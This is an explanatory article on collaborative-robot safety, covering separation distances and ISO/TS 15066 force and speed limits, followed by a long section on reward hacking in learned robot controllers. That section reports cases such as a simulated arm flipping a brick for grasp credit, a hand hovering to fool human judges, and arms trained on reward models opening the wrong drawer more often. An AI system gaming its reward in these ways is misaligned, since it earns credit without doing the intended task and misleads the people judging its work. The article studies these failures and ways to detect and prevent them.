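Some robot arms work beside people without a fence, using one of two methods. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the arm so that it is at rest before anyone can reach it. Power and force limiting lets a moving arm touch people but keeps its speed and force low enough that the contact stays below set limits. The 2011 robot standard did not address such shared workspaces (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, 2026). ISO covered them in a 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, and in 2025 moved its contents into the second part of the robot standard, ISO 10218-2. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reports that the contact limits did not change in the move, so earlier experiments on them are still relevant.

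### Stopping before contact

In speed and separation monitoring, a laser scanner or camera measures how far the person is from the arm. The safety controller compares this with a protective distance,

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C.

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the time the system takes to react, T_s is the time the arm then needs to brake, and B is the distance the arm covers while braking. C combines the two allowances from the light-curtain formula, for reaching in and for measurement errors.

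Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards an arm that approaches at 1.0. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the arm brakes in 0.3, and the allowances come to 0.2 metres. If the arm slows evenly, its average speed while braking is 0.5 metres per second, so it covers another 0.15 metres. The distance is

S = 1.6 × 0.4 + 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 1.09 metres.

The person's walking accounts for 0.64 metres of this distance. According to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), a system that doesn't measure how fast people move has to assume the same walking speed as for a light curtain, so in both cases someone who runs can reach the arm before it stops.

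The same survey calculates a distance of only 0.24 metres for the UR10e, a common collaborative arm, at a speed of 5 metres per second. That figure leaves out the allowances for reaching in and for the person's position. It also assumes that the arm brakes in 0.1 seconds and travels 5 centimetres as it does, but an arm that slows evenly from that speed in that time travels 25 centimetres. Correcting this alone raises the distance to 0.44 metres.

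Engineers can also run the calculation in reverse to find the highest speed allowed at a given distance. The results below assume that the arm always brakes at 3.3 metres per second squared, as in the first example.

| Distance to the person | Highest speed towards them |
|---|---|
| 0.36 m | 0 |
| 0.50 m | 0.23 m/s |
| 0.70 m | 0.52 m/s |
| 1.09 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 2.12 m | 2.0 m/s |

At less than 36 centimetres the arm has to stand still, although a person may then walk up and touch it.

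Many cells use a simpler rule based on zones. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes a green zone where the robot runs at full speed, a yellow one where it slows down and a red one where it stops. In the cell described in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), the speed rises linearly from zero at the edge of the inner field to its full value at the edge of the outer one. With the numbers in the table, a linear rise from 0.36 to 2.12 metres would allow 0.83 metres per second at 1.09 metres. The full calculation allows 1.0, so the simpler rule is safe here but makes the robot slower.

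How close a person may come depends on which two points the system measures between. If it measures from the robot's base, it must assume that the arm might be stretched out towards the person. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) instead used a depth camera to measure between points on the person's body and points on the arm. This restricted the robot less than a stop zone around its base did, but the system could misjudge the distance when something blocked the camera's view of part of the body. A sensor used this way must also meet the required Performance Level.

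### Driverless trucks

ISO 3691-4, the international standard for driverless trucks, requires a truck to detect people in its path and stop before its rigid parts hit them. Most trucks detect people with laser scanners mounted near the floor, which scan a field ahead of the truck. The field must extend farther at higher speeds because the truck needs more distance to brake.

For example, suppose a loaded truck takes 0.2 seconds to react, brakes at 1.0 metre per second squared and has a margin of 0.2 metres. At 2.0 metres per second, it travels 0.4 metres before braking and 2.0 metres while braking, so with the margin its protective field must extend 2.6 metres ahead. The field must extend 0.9 metres at 1.0 metre per second and about 0.3 metres at 0.3 metres per second.

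A truck's safety controller switches between fields according to the measured speed, and often the steering angle, because a truck that always used the longest field would stop for every shelf it approached in a tight turn. This makes the speed measurement part of the safety function, because a truck that measures 1.0 metre per second when it is travelling at 2.0 will use a field 1.7 metres too short.

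A 2.6-metre field protects someone standing still. The truck takes 2.2 seconds to stop, and in that time a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second would cover 3.5 metres and meet it while it was still moving. This problem is smaller for robot arms because they brake in less time. A truck can also pin someone against a wall or rack. Where there is too little room beside the route to step aside, ISO 3691-4 requires extra measures, such as lower speeds and warnings.

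Lengthening the scanner's field does not protect a person outside its scanning plane, such as the worker killed under the forks of a driverless forklift in 2015.

### How fast may an arm touch someone?

Under power and force limiting, the permitted speed depends heavily on whether the body part can move away. The standard calls contact transient if the arm pushes a hand or shoulder aside, and quasi-static if it clamps the body part against something, such as a table. According to IBF Solutions, the standard limits both force and pressure. Force is usually the relevant limit for broad surfaces such as padding, and pressure for edges on tools and workpieces.

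The speed limit follows from a simple model of a collision, which Zanella and colleagues derive step by step. A robot of mass m_R moves at speed v and hits a body part of mass m_H that is at rest. The flesh between them acts as a spring of stiffness k. It compresses until both masses move at the same speed, which by conservation of momentum is

u = m_R v / (m_R + m_H).

By that moment, the moving masses have lost kinetic energy of

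½ m_R v² − ½ (m_R + m_H) u² = ½ μ v², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H).

The spring has stored this energy. A spring pressed with force F stores F²/(2k), so

½ μ v² = F²/(2k), and therefore v = F / √(μk).

If F is the largest force the body part may experience, v is the highest permitted speed.

The formula uses effective mass, which is the share of the robot's or body's mass that takes part in the collision. The standard estimates the robot's effective mass, m_R, as its load plus half the mass of its moving parts. If the palletising arm's moving parts weigh 10 kilograms and its box another 10, m_R is 15 kilograms. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the standard's values for the body. A hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms, a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and a force limit of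 140 newtons for clamping. A thigh has an effective mass of 75 kilograms, since a standing person can't pull it away.

For a free contact, the standard doubles the force limit, because tissue tolerates a brief load better than a lasting one. The hand's limit is then 280 newtons. With μ = 15 × 0.6 / 15.6 = 0.58 kilograms,

v = 280 / √(0.58 × 75,000) = 1.35 metres per second.

A trapped hand can't move away, so it behaves like a very large mass, and μ becomes the robot's full 15 kilograms:

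v = 140 / √(15 × 75,000) = 0.13 metres per second.

The following table gives the results for other parts of the body and the same robot.

| Body part | Force limit when clamped | Speed limit, free | Speed limit, clamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 1.35 m/s | 0.13 m/s |
| Lower arm | 160 N | 1.20 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 0.54 m/s | 0.23 m/s |
| Face | 65 N | 0.13 m/s | 0.06 m/s |

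The limit for free contact with the face is so low partly because the standard does not double the force limits for the face and skull. Several of these speeds are below the 250 millimetres per second allowed during teaching, a limit that gives a programmer time to get out of the way but doesn't make contact harmless.

Zanella and colleagues point out a gap in the standard's method. The standard halves the permitted force for clamping but does not tell engineers to treat the trapped body part as immovable. An engineer who keeps the hand's mass at 0.6 kilograms gets a speed limit of 0.67 metres per second. According to the same spring model, a 15-kilogram robot arm moving at that speed would press on a trapped hand with about 710 newtons, five times the permitted clamping force.

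Others think the formula is too strict. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) calls it "severely conservative", in part because it assumes that the robot and the body part don't bounce off each other. Zanella and colleagues reply convincingly that the force peaks when the flesh is most compressed, before any bounce, so a bounce can't reduce the peak. The 2023 paper's other objection, that half the moving mass is a poor estimate of an arm's effective mass, is stronger, because the effective mass depends on the arm's posture and the direction of impact. But the true value can be higher than the estimate as well as lower, and when it is higher, the formula allows too much speed.

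### Where the force limits come from

The limits are meant to keep contact below the onset of pain, which begins well before injury. The pressure limits come mainly from a study at the University of Mainz, which Muttray, Melia and colleagues (2014) describe in *Kollaborierende Roboter*. They tested 100 healthy adults, 40 of them metalworkers, at 29 places on the body. A machine pressed a small probe against each place with steadily rising force until the person first felt pain.

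*Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* reports that the force at which people felt pain varied widely. At the jaw muscle, the median threshold was 15 newtons, and the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile was 9 to 26. At the pad of the index finger, the median was 58 and the range 35 to 102. Men and metalworkers tolerated more force, and age made little difference. The 12,047 measurements caused only 16 bruises, all minor. In the paper, DGUV, which financed the study, considers the thresholds safe for healthy people but cautions against applying them to people who are ill.

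The force limits have a weaker basis. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) reports that these limits were preliminary estimates from earlier literature. To replace them, the researchers tested 112 people at 28 places on the body. For clamping, an operator turned a crank to press a probe into the skin until the person released it with a switch. For impacts, a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kilograms struck the same place repeatedly, slightly faster each time, until the person said it hurt. The participants wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds on headphones so they wouldn't tense up before the blow.

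Behrens and colleagues propose a clamping limit of 150 newtons for the back of the hand, close to the standard's 140. They propose 60 to 80 newtons for the chest, about half of what the standard allows, and 60 instead of 110 for the abdomen. The difference is larger for impacts on the chest, where they propose 110 newtons and the standard allows 280. Since the permitted speed is proportional to the force, the chest's speed limit in the table above would fall from 0.54 to 0.21 metres per second.

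The experiments give some support to the rule that free contact may involve twice as much force as clamping. With a blunt probe, the pain limit for impacts was on average 1.8 times the limit for clamping, but the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.7 depending on the body part. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, a trial on two parts of the body, also found a ratio of about two.

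Even a correct limit would not rule out pain. The standard's pressure limits, like those that Behrens and colleagues propose, correspond to the 75th percentile of people's pain thresholds, at which three-quarters of the group have already felt pain. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, pain likewise began below the standard's limits, while the most that people could bear was above them. Few of those who reached that maximum had even minor bruises. A contact at the limit is therefore likely to hurt many workers but unlikely to injure them. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising and swelling begin at about three times the load at which pain does, and suggest a debate on whether pain is too strict a criterion. However, they know of only one pilot study that has tested the onset of injury on several people, so there is little evidence to support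 a looser criterion.

### Sharp tools and the head

Pressure is force divided by contact area, so a narrow edge reaches a pressure limit at a low force. Behrens and colleagues propose a limit of 170 newtons per square centimetre for clamping the back of the hand. An edge that touches half a square centimetre reaches this at 85 newtons, and the permitted speed for a trapped hand then falls from 0.13 to 0.08 metres per second. Behrens and colleagues class contacts that small as sharp, and the standard doesn't allow sharp shapes on the surface of a collaborative robot. The spring model doesn't describe cutting or piercing, so it can't give a safe speed for an arm that holds a knife.

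The Mainz pressure values may also be too high. Behrens and colleagues repeated the test on 11 people with the same type of probe, and the Mainz values were on average 2.8 times as high as theirs. For the abdomen, the Mainz team reported a pressure of 335 newtons per square centimetre but a force of only 36 newtons. Soft tissue would have spread the load over at least a square centimetre of the probe, so the force should have been roughly ten times as high. Eleven people are too few to establish new limits, but the mismatch between force and pressure doesn't depend on the size of the group. If the Mainz pressures are too high, the standard protects people least from edges and corners.

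The evidence for the head and neck is thin because some tests are too risky for volunteers. In the 2022 study, doctors ruled out any test on the neck muscle because a blow there might damage important nerves. The team instead estimated values for the neck muscle by multiplying the temple results by 1.2, the ratio between the two places in the Mainz data. The team tested other parts of the head on only about 20 people. The study proposed limits of 60 newtons for the temple and 110 for the forehead, while the standard has a single value of 130 for the skull and forehead. An engineer can avoid relying on these numbers by keeping the arm's path below head height, though a worker may still bend down.

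### Do real collisions match the formula?

In *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020), Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues drove two collaborative arms down onto a force sensor 934 times. The sensor was as stiff as a hand and was fixed to a table to mimic a trapped hand. Within one robot's workspace, the force at a given speed could more than double depending on where the arm hit. It was highest close to the robot's base and near the table. The formula for estimating this force uses one mass for the whole workspace, so it overestimated the force in some places and underestimated it in others.

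For the UR10e, whose effective mass without a load is also about 15 kilograms, the formula gives a speed of 0.13 metres per second. At a point 0.8 metres from the base and 0.4 metres above it, the measured force stayed below 140 newtons at speeds up to 0.16 metres per second. The arm also bounced back after hitting the sensor instead of continuing to press. Svarny and colleagues therefore argue that the 280-newton limit applies, which would allow a speed of 0.36 metres per second.

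Whether this is allowed depends on how one reads the standard. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a paper on different interpretations of the specification, notes that one passage defines the types of contact by whether the body part can move away, while another also considers how long the force lasts. If a robot traps a hand and releases it within a tenth of a second, the hand is clamped under the first definition, but the brief peak in force could count as transient contact under the second. The higher speed also depends on the robot's software making it bounce back every time.

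In a second series, Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, measured 2,250 collisions with and without a padded, pressure-sensitive cover. In free contacts, padding lowered the peak force by 40 to 46%, and it made no difference whether the cover also triggered a stop. This fits a warning in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) that robots react too slowly to a collision to reduce the first spike of force much. In clamping contacts, which last longer, the robot's reaction did affect the peak force. Connecting the UR10e's cover to the robot's strictest available stop cut the peak by 56% compared with no cover, while connecting it to a gentler stop cut it by 10%.

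The series also included an industrial arm weighing about 255 kilograms. When the sensor was free to slide away, the contact force stayed below 280 newtons at speeds up to 0.6 metres per second, even without padding. When the sensor was fixed, the force at one position exceeded 500 newtons at speeds above 0.3 metres per second, although the cover had triggered a stop. As the formula predicts, a heavy arm is far more dangerous to a trapped hand than to a free one. Removing places where a hand can get trapped, for example by leaving a wider gap above the table, may therefore reduce the danger more than buying a lighter robot.

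### What the limits cost, and how planners recover some of it

An arm moving at 0.13 metres per second takes 2.3 seconds to descend 30 centimetres. At 0.36 metres per second, the speed Svarny and colleagues measured as acceptable, it takes 0.8 seconds. They also calculate that, with a limit of 140 newtons, a padded cover raises the UR10e's permitted speed from 0.13 to 0.26 metres per second. The cover costs 9,000 to 16,000 euros, depending on the robot.

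How much a speed limit slows the whole cycle depends on how much of the path the strictest limit covers. In the earlier example, the palletising arm needed 5.0 seconds per box, including two 1-metre moves of 0.8 seconds each. If the clamping limit for hands applied along both moves, each would take 7.6 seconds and output would fall from 720 boxes an hour to about 190. If a hand could get trapped only in the last 10 centimetres of each move, the arm could travel at up to 1.35 metres per second before that, and output would be about 540 boxes an hour. But if the arm could hit someone's face anywhere on the way, the limit would again be 0.13 metres per second for the entire move.

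Zanella and colleagues calculated a similar range of speed limits for the Panda, a light research arm. Without information about which body part the robot might hit, or whether it might trap that part, its speed must be limited to 0.10 metres per second, the value for a trapped face. For free contact with an arm or the torso, the limit can be more than ten times as high. Using a fixed estimate of the robot's mass instead of calculating it for each posture and direction lowers the permitted speed by 10 to 44%, depending on the body part. Slow robots can still be worthwhile. The researchers cite work in which people and robots together cut cycle times by up to 50% compared with people alone.

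Much of the lost time comes from applying a strict limit where it isn't needed. *A General Safety Framework* criticises most force-limiting methods for assuming that contact is always possible, which keeps the robot slow even when the person is far away. Some systems therefore switch between the two methods, running at full speed while nobody is near and slowing to a speed that is safe for contact as someone approaches. The robot in *Safe physical HRI* began to slow at 1.58 metres. Switching also avoids some complete stops, because an arm that is allowed to touch people doesn't have to stop before they reach it.

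A motion planner can include these limits in its calculation. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) writes both methods as limits on the robot's speed towards the person and looks for the fastest motion that satisfies them. When the person is 0.7 metres away, the earlier table allows 0.52 metres per second. An arm moving at 60 degrees to the line between it and the person approaches them at only half its speed, so it may travel at 1.03 metres per second. The planner may also choose a longer path if it takes less time. A straight 1-metre path directly towards the person's side of the cell takes 1.9 seconds at 0.52 metres per second, while a 1.4-metre detour that permits 1.0 metre per second takes 1.4 seconds.

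A planner that predicts where a person will be will sometimes be wrong. As long as the safety controller measures the real distance and enforces the limit independently, a wrong prediction only causes a delay, because the arm slows or stops on a path that the planner expected to be clear. Engineers can also use past observations to design the cell. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* proposes recording where people usually stand, then adjusting the layout of the zones and comparing cycle time and floor space. The protective distance must still be large enough to protect someone who stands in a new place.

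## What do learned controllers do when their reward leaves something out?

Unlike a motion planner, a learned controller has no readable list of limits it must satisfy. Anything its reward omits can get better or worse during training without changing the score, which makes reward hacking possible.

### When does training count as reward hacking?

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, define reward hacking for a single step of training. Let J(π) be the total reward that a controller π earns on average under the stated reward, and J\*(π) what it would earn under the reward its designers had in mind. A step that changes π into π′ is reward hacking if

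J(π′) > J(π) but J\*(π′) < J\*(π).

Designers rarely write J\* down, so this definition is usable only in experiments that measure the intended result separately.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines mathematically whether two rewards can conflict in this way, and gives the example of a robot that cleans a house. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each, but the stated reward counts only the attic. The robot then earns 1 point for cleaning the attic and nothing for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one.

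Adding the bedroom to the stated reward solves the problem only if the robot always either cleans a given room or leaves it. In that case, the stated reward is never higher for a result that the owner considers worse. If the robot may act at random, the stated reward can be higher for worse behaviour. For example, cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 points on average under the stated reward, while always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0. To the owner, the first behaviour is worth 0.5 and the second is worth 1.

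Skalse and colleagues prove that such conflicts are almost unavoidable. If a controller can choose its actions with any probabilities, two rewards are free of conflict only when they rank all behaviours identically or when one of them rates all behaviours equally. The proof doesn't establish how often training finds a conflict. Skalse and colleagues cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built imperfect rewards for nine settings and observed reward hacking in five.

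### Early robot cases

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated arm to stack one Lego brick on another. When they rewarded only a finished stack, the arm learned nothing, because random movements almost never produce one. So they added smaller rewards for intermediate steps, including 0.25 for a grasp. They assumed the arm must be holding the brick whenever it was at least 3 centimetres above the table, and their program counted that as a grasp. In one version, the program measured the height at the wrong point on the brick, and the arm learned to flip the brick instead of lifting it.

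Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, explain that the program measured the height of the brick's bottom face, which is on top when the brick lies upside down. The arm received a fixed reward for any height above 3 centimetres, according to a reply in the comments on the LessWrong copy of that article, though people often retell the case as if the reward had grown with height. In another version, the arm didn't stack the brick because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. Popov and colleagues fixed these errors, and their final controllers stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials.

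The other well-known case, also from 2017, involved human judges. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell it in *AI Finds A Way*, using the original team's description. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the clip that came closer to grasping an object. The team trained a reward model on these choices, then used its scores to train the hand. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. Even a reward model that reproduced the judges' choices perfectly would have rewarded this. The team solved the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

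*AI Finds A Way* collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by learning systems, 16 of them newly written by the researchers involved. In one, Batra and colleagues searched for as many gaits as possible for a simulated humanoid robot, classifying each by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. Such experiments normally end a trial when the robot's torso drops below a certain height. The researchers removed that rule to see what would happen, and assumed that the robot could not move without its feet touching the ground. The robot fell over at once and learned to push itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost never touching the ground. The height rule, which had looked like a way to save computing time, had also been preventing this kind of movement.

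In another account, researchers tried to make simulated robots more robust by training a second program to disturb them. This program changed the resistance of a robot's joints while the robot was learning to move, and its reward was the difference in score between two robot controllers. The researchers wanted disturbances that one controller could handle and the other could still learn to. Instead, the program made the task easier for one controller and applied much stronger forces to the other. It appeared to distinguish between them, though the researchers never fully worked out how.

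Physical equipment can produce similar surprises. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an automated search to design a circuit that would produce a steady signal at 25 kilohertz. The best-scoring circuit was a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers. Those signals were stable for the 2 milliseconds that the scoring program measured.

Dharna and colleagues chose these accounts because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how common such behaviour is. It also can't show what a different reward would have produced, because most of the accounts describe one system without a comparison. A recent experiment with a robot and a drawer provides such a comparison.

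### The wrong drawer

Reward models for robots have become more general since 2017. Some can now score a video of almost any task against a written instruction, so engineers don't have to write a new reward for each job. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a robot trains on such scores.

The researchers started with a simulated arm that had been trained on demonstrations to open the middle drawer of a cabinet but usually failed. A published reward model called Robometer took eight frames of each attempt, along with the instruction "open the middle drawer", and estimated the probability that the attempt had succeeded. That estimate was the reward for 5,040 training attempts. The researchers repeated the training five times and tested each controller from the same 512 starting conditions.

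They measured the results from the simulator's data, which Robometer never received. An attempt was a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimetres open. It was a wrong-drawer failure if the middle drawer did not open that far and the upper drawer, which was already partly open, opened more than 20 millimetres further. For comparison, they trained five more controllers directly on how far the middle drawer had opened. They also tried a second reward model, RoboReward-8B.

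| Reward used in training | Change in successes | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| True task completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Training on Robometer raised the arm's success rate from 17.2% to about 27%, but it also raised the share of attempts in which the arm opened the wrong drawer from 14.1% to 25%. The small rise in wrong-drawer failures under the control reward is within the margin of error. The robot, the task and the training method were the same in each case, so the reward must have caused the difference. Three further training runs per reward gave similar results.

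Whether this meets the definition of reward hacking depends on how bad it is to open the wrong drawer. If a success scores 1 point, a wrong drawer loses c points and any other failure scores 0, training changed the intended score by 0.102 − 0.109c, which is negative if c is greater than 0.94. In a kitchen, c may be well below that. In a factory, opening the wrong valve could cost far more than a successful cycle earns. But even with no penalty for wrong drawers, the controllers trained on true completion did at least as well.

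The effect also appeared on a physical robot. Luo and colleagues built a matching cabinet and ran the simulation-trained controllers on a Franka Research 3 arm, with 120 trials for each condition. After training on Robometer, the arm opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, up from 8.3%, and the right one in 17.5%, up from 10.8%. Controllers trained on true completion opened the wrong drawer in 10.0% of trials and the right one in 20.0%. The wrong-drawer rate was therefore 14.2 percentage points higher with Robometer than with true completion. The 95% interval runs from about 4 to 25 points, so the direction of the difference is fairly certain but its size is not.

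### Why successes and failures rise together

Training of this kind usually balances two aims: raising the reward and staying close to the original controller. A number β sets how heavily departures from the original count, so a small β allows strong optimisation. If all attempts with the same outcome receive the same score r, the best possible compromise gives that outcome a new frequency of

p_new = p_old × exp(r/β) / Z,

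where Z is the sum of p_old × exp(r/β) over all outcomes and makes the new frequencies add up to 1. If the scores vary within an outcome, the average of exp(r/β) takes the place of exp(r/β).

Take an invented robot that succeeds in 20% of its attempts, handles the wrong object in 10% and achieves nothing in the other 70%. The reward model gives these outcomes scores of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1. With β = 0.5, the three products are

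- success: 0.20 × exp(1.4) = 0.811
- wrong object: 0.10 × exp(1.2) = 0.332
- nothing achieved: 0.70 × exp(0.2) = 0.855

The three values add up to 1.998, and dividing each by this total gives 40.6% successes, 16.6% wrong-object failures and 42.8% attempts that achieve nothing. The table shows what happens as optimisation gets stronger.

| β | Success | Wrong object | Nothing achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
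| Before training | 20.0% | 10.0% | 70.0% |
| 0.5 | 40.6% | 16.6% | 42.8% |
| 0.25 | 60.5% | 20.3% | 19.2% |
| 0.1 | 83.9% | 15.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.05 | 93.7% | 6.3% | 0.0% |

Wrong-object failures double at first, even though the reward model correctly scores them below successes. Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more frequent if it scores above the average for all attempts, which is 0.27 here. These failures start to decline only once most of the attempts that achieve nothing are gone and most of the other attempts are successes.

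Robometer's scores for the original arm fit this pattern, averaging 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts. In a related study with a different starting controller, Luo and colleagues compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. After training, 302 failures of other kinds had become successes and 189 had become wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes had become wrong-drawer failures, while 50 wrong-drawer failures had become successes.

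Stronger optimisation helps in the invented example only because successes score highest. In another experiment, training could select only from 24 fixed patterns of random input to the controller, and some that often opened the wrong drawer scored highest. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54. The engineers would at least have been alerted by the falling success rate.

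### Why the usual checks miss it

Engineers commonly check that a reward model separates successes from failures and that the robot succeeds more often after training. In the drawer experiment, both checks gave good results.

A standard measure of separation is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Robometer reached 0.850 on the original arm's attempts. But of the 424 failures, 352 were attempts that had opened neither drawer far enough to count, and these were easy to recognise. Against them, the value was 0.914. Against the 72 wrong-drawer failures, it was only 0.539. The overall figure is the weighted average:

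(352/424) × 0.914 + (72/424) × 0.539 = 0.850.

A reward model's accuracy on easy cases hides its errors on hard ones, and training then makes the hard cases more common. The reward model Robometer didn't connect the instruction to the right drawer. When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, it still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one.

The success rate fails as a check because it doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. An engineer who saw it rise from 17% to 27% would correctly conclude that training was working. But without a control trained on true completion, the engineer couldn't tell from the success rate that a quarter of attempts now opened the wrong drawer.

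### Predicting the effect before training

The formula needs only the original controller's attempts and their scores, so it can give a warning before any training. Luo and colleagues tested this with a simulated arm that had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block. A decoy cube, either blue or almost the same red, lay nearby.

The original controller chose a cube by its position, so stacks with the wrong cube mostly replaced correct ones. The researchers therefore compared the scores of those two outcomes instead of using the average for all attempts. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks that used the cube from one position, whichever cube it was. When the nearly red decoy lay there, wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and correct ones 0.55, so the researchers predicted that wrong stacks would increase. Training raised their rate from 20% to 69%. The researchers predicted no increase for two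 other arrangements, one with the cubes swapped and one that mixed both decoy colours. In both, wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero and successes rose to more than 80%.

The researchers recommend running the original controller a few hundred times, labelling each outcome, and comparing the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they compete with. The comparison correctly predicted the direction in all nine studies where they tried it, and they made seven of the nine predictions before training. Labelling 120 to 512 attempts is far less work than labelling the 5,040 in a single training run.

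The check has the same weakness as the reward, however, because someone has to think of the failure first. Luo and colleagues knew to count wrong drawers, but a team that had sorted attempts only into successes and failures would have had no separate average for wrong drawers. The check also can't assess behaviour that the original controller never shows, and the researchers note that training creates some new behaviour.

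### Taking away the credit

The most effective repair that needed no human labels was to change the images given to the reward model. After each simulated attempt, Luo and colleagues copied the final scene, moved every object the instruction didn't name back to its starting position, and rendered the video frames again. If the arm had opened the upper drawer, the new frames showed that drawer in its original position, so the arm got no credit for moving it.

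With this re-rendered reward, successes at the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, almost the same as with true completion. In the stacking arrangement where wrong stacks had reached 69%, they fell to zero, and successes rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, the new controllers opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials and succeeded in 18.3%. As a control, the researchers re-rendered the images without moving anything back. Wrong-object failures rose again, so the improvement came from the reset.

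A simpler rule withheld the reward whenever an unnamed object moved. It did not work for the drawers because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers too.

The reset removes the benefit of moving the wrong object but adds no penalty for it. This is enough for a drawer. In a factory, the instruction "put the box on the pallet" doesn't mention people either. If the arm pushed someone aside, the reset picture would show that person back in place and unharmed, and the reward model would score the attempt as if the push hadn't happened. Such a reward would therefore need a separate rule against contact.

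Opryshko and colleagues propose a more general defence. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, their program trains two temporary copies of the controller, one with that experience and one without. It scores both using what the system had already learned about rewards, and discards the experience if the copy trained with it scores lower. In three simulated robot tasks, the researchers planted false bonuses, such as a hidden button worth 50 points. The ordinary controllers learned to collect the bonuses, while the protected ones performed about as well as controllers trained on the true reward.

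The method needs initial data that contains no reward hacking, so that the program has a sound basis for comparison. Such data was easy to get for planted bonuses, which random movements seldom triggered. It would be harder to get for the drawer task, because the original arm already opened the wrong drawer in 14% of attempts and received high scores for it.

### What should a reward model have to prove?

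*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 programs that score robot behaviour, which it calls verifiers. Besides supplying the reward in training, a verifier can select recordings for a training set, rank finished controllers, or approve or block a command during operation.

These uses require different kinds of reliability. A training set can usually tolerate a verifier that wrongly accepts 2% of ordinary recordings. But a controller trained on the verifier's scores learns whatever behaviour scores highest, which may include the cases the verifier gets wrong. Wan and colleagues therefore argue that a verifier used for training or for run-time checks must have no errors that this kind of optimisation can find. Average accuracy on ordinary recordings is weak evidence that it has none.

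They recommend nine measurements. Six describe a verifier under ordinary conditions:

- the number of independent trials behind each success rate
- false acceptances and false rejections, counted separately
- the kind of recordings used in the test
- agreement with human judges, and of the judges with each other
- whether the scores match the observed success rates
- the change in accuracy on a different robot

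The other three examine what happens under optimisation. One is the verifier's error rate before and after it has trained a controller. Another is the number of false acceptances that a deliberate search can find. The last compares the score gain during training with the gain according to a panel of other verifiers, which had no part in the training:

transfer = (gain according to the panel) / (gain according to the training verifier).

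If the training verifier's average score rises from 0.30 to 0.50 and the panel's rises from 0.30 to 0.35, the ratio of the gains is 0.05/0.20 = 0.25, so only a quarter of the apparent improvement shows up in the panel's scores.

The drawer experiment shows a risk of relying on this ratio. RoboReward-8B gave both successes and wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.95. A panel of similar reward models would have confirmed much of Robometer's gain, because its members share the same weakness. The panel needs at least one member with a different source of information, such as the simulator's record of each drawer's final position or a person who knows which drawer to check. Counting false acceptances separately helps only if the count also distinguishes wrong drawers from drawers that never moved.

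Wan and colleagues also report that, across benchmarks that measure safety separately from success, robots that complete more tasks are not safer. A factory that compares controllers by success rate alone could therefore choose the more dangerous one.

### Could this injure someone in a factory?

The robot results here come from laboratories and simulations, and the tasks included no people. The drawer controllers succeeded in at most a fifth of the trials on the physical arm, too few for almost any production job. The experiments show that training can make a specific unwanted action more frequent and that the change carries over to a physical robot. They don't measure how often this happens in industry or whether it hurts anyone.

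The formula suggests that a good controller may be less vulnerable than a poor one. Suppose the invented robot already succeeds in 90% of its attempts, handles the wrong object in 2% and achieves nothing in 8%. With the same scores as before, the average is 0.65. Handling the wrong object scores 0.6, which is now below average, so further training makes it rarer. This protection disappears if the reward model scores the wrong action above the right one, as Robometer did in some of the experiments. It is weakest when a robot starts learning a new job.

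Independent safety functions and run-time checks on commands would still limit the harm. But an arm can open the wrong valve while staying within the usual limits on its position and speed.

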